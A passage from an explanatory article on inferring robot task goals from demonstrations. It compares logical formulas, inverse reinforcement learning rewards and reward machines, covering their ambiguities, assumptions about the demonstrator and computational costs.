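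Demonstrations can also leave a formula ambiguous. For example, a learner can't infer a rule against lava from demonstrations in a grid without any. Formulas have no equivalent of potential shaping, partly because formula learners consider far fewer candidates. A reward learner would also have much less ambiguity if it could only choose between banning a tile, rewarding it and ignoring it. The IRL theorems also assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's exact action probabilities, which neither kind of learner can get from a handful of demonstrations.

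### Assumptions about the demonstrator

More environments don't help if the learner knows nothing about how the demonstrator turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person's behaviour into a reward and a "planner", which includes all their skills and biases. Any reward can explain any behaviour if the learner is free to choose the planner. For instance, these three explanations fit everything a person does:

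- They want nothing and act this way regardless.
- They get a reward for each action they take and always choose the action with the highest immediate reward.
- They get a penalty for each action they take and always choose the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations favors these three explanations, because they are about as simple as any explanation can be. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases is more complex, and it competes with an account of similar complexity in which the person has the opposite goals and plans to defeat them.

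The argument also applies to formulas. Someone who always lays the plate first may want that order, or may want the reverse and always fail. In the gridworld, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues could rule out such reversed goals only by assuming that the demonstrator does better than chance, which is reasonable but doesn't come from the demonstrations.

Skalse and Abate study how wrong a learner's assumptions about the demonstrator can be before IRL fails. A learner that uses the common Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more probable, still infers the right optimal behaviour from any demonstrator who has some chance of taking every action but takes the best ones most often. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is perfectly optimal has no such tolerance. Assuming the wrong discount factor also removes the guarantee, which is a concern because behavioural research suggests that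 people don't discount at a constant rate. The gridworld likelihoods for formulas avoid this mistake because they have no discount factor, but they still depend on a model of how people choose.

### Combining formulas and rewards

Reward machines keep track of past events, as a formula can, and assign numerical rewards. For the drying task, a machine could have one state for "dry" and one for "wet", and give a reward of 1 for recharging while dry and −1 for recharging while wet. Pairing these states with the tiles, as in planning for several formulas at once, turns a grid with 16 tiles into an MDP with 32 states.

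Once the SAT solver described earlier has found a machine's states and transitions, Shehab and colleagues use IRL to find its rewards. The result can still be ambiguous. In their block-stacking task, stacking the blocks in the right order gives a reward of 1 at every later step, while passing through a forbidden arrangement gives a reward of 0.2 once and none afterwards. When they allowed the machine four states, more than 1,000 machines fitted the behaviour.

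The 2026 method by Shehab and colleagues, which also infers the labels, takes a lot of computation even on a small grid. For a robot patrolling four rooms on 16 tiles, using every history of up to nine steps produced 414 million constraints (about 25 GB), and the whole process took two hours. Choosing informative histories reduced this to 292,000 constraints and one hour, and with the better of two settings, the method found the right machine and labels in 97% of 30 trials. Since it still needs an hour for 16 tiles, the method is far from being able to learn from camera images.

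A learner can also infer only the constraints and take the rest of the task as given. If people want to reach a recharging tile quickly but all detour around the red tiles, a ban on red explains why. *ILCL* (2025) learns logical constraints from demonstrations that obey temporal rules.

The simplest way to combine the two is to use a formula to rule out unacceptable runs and a learned reward to choose among the rest. In the example with made-up numbers, the formula "never touch lava" would remove the third route, and the robot would take the safe route, whose total is 0.51, however small the learned lava penalty. This works without putting the formula and the reward on a common scale. The robot still needs a fallback for grids where no route is safe, and if the formula wrongly bans a colour just because it never appeared in the demonstrations, the reward can't override the ban.

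### Which tasks suit which route

Formulas suit tasks with a few recognisable events, where good performance elsewhere can't compensate for breaking a rule. For example, a robot may have to sterilise instruments before each use. The order matters, sensors can detect each step, and working faster doesn't make up for skipping one. Formulas are also the better choice when someone will later add rules or move the robot to a different building where the same kinds of events occur.

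Learned rewards suit tasks where success comes in degrees and the relevant features are hard to name, such as walking smoothly or straightening a bedsheet. They work best when the robot operates in conditions similar to those in the demonstrations, or when the demonstrations cover several environments.

Many practical tasks have some requirements that suit a formula and others that suit a reward. A formula can state in two clauses that a hospital delivery robot must stay out of operating theatres and must collect a medicine before delivering it. It is easier to learn a reward for how much space the robot should leave around a bed and how long a detour is worth taking to avoid a crowded corridor.
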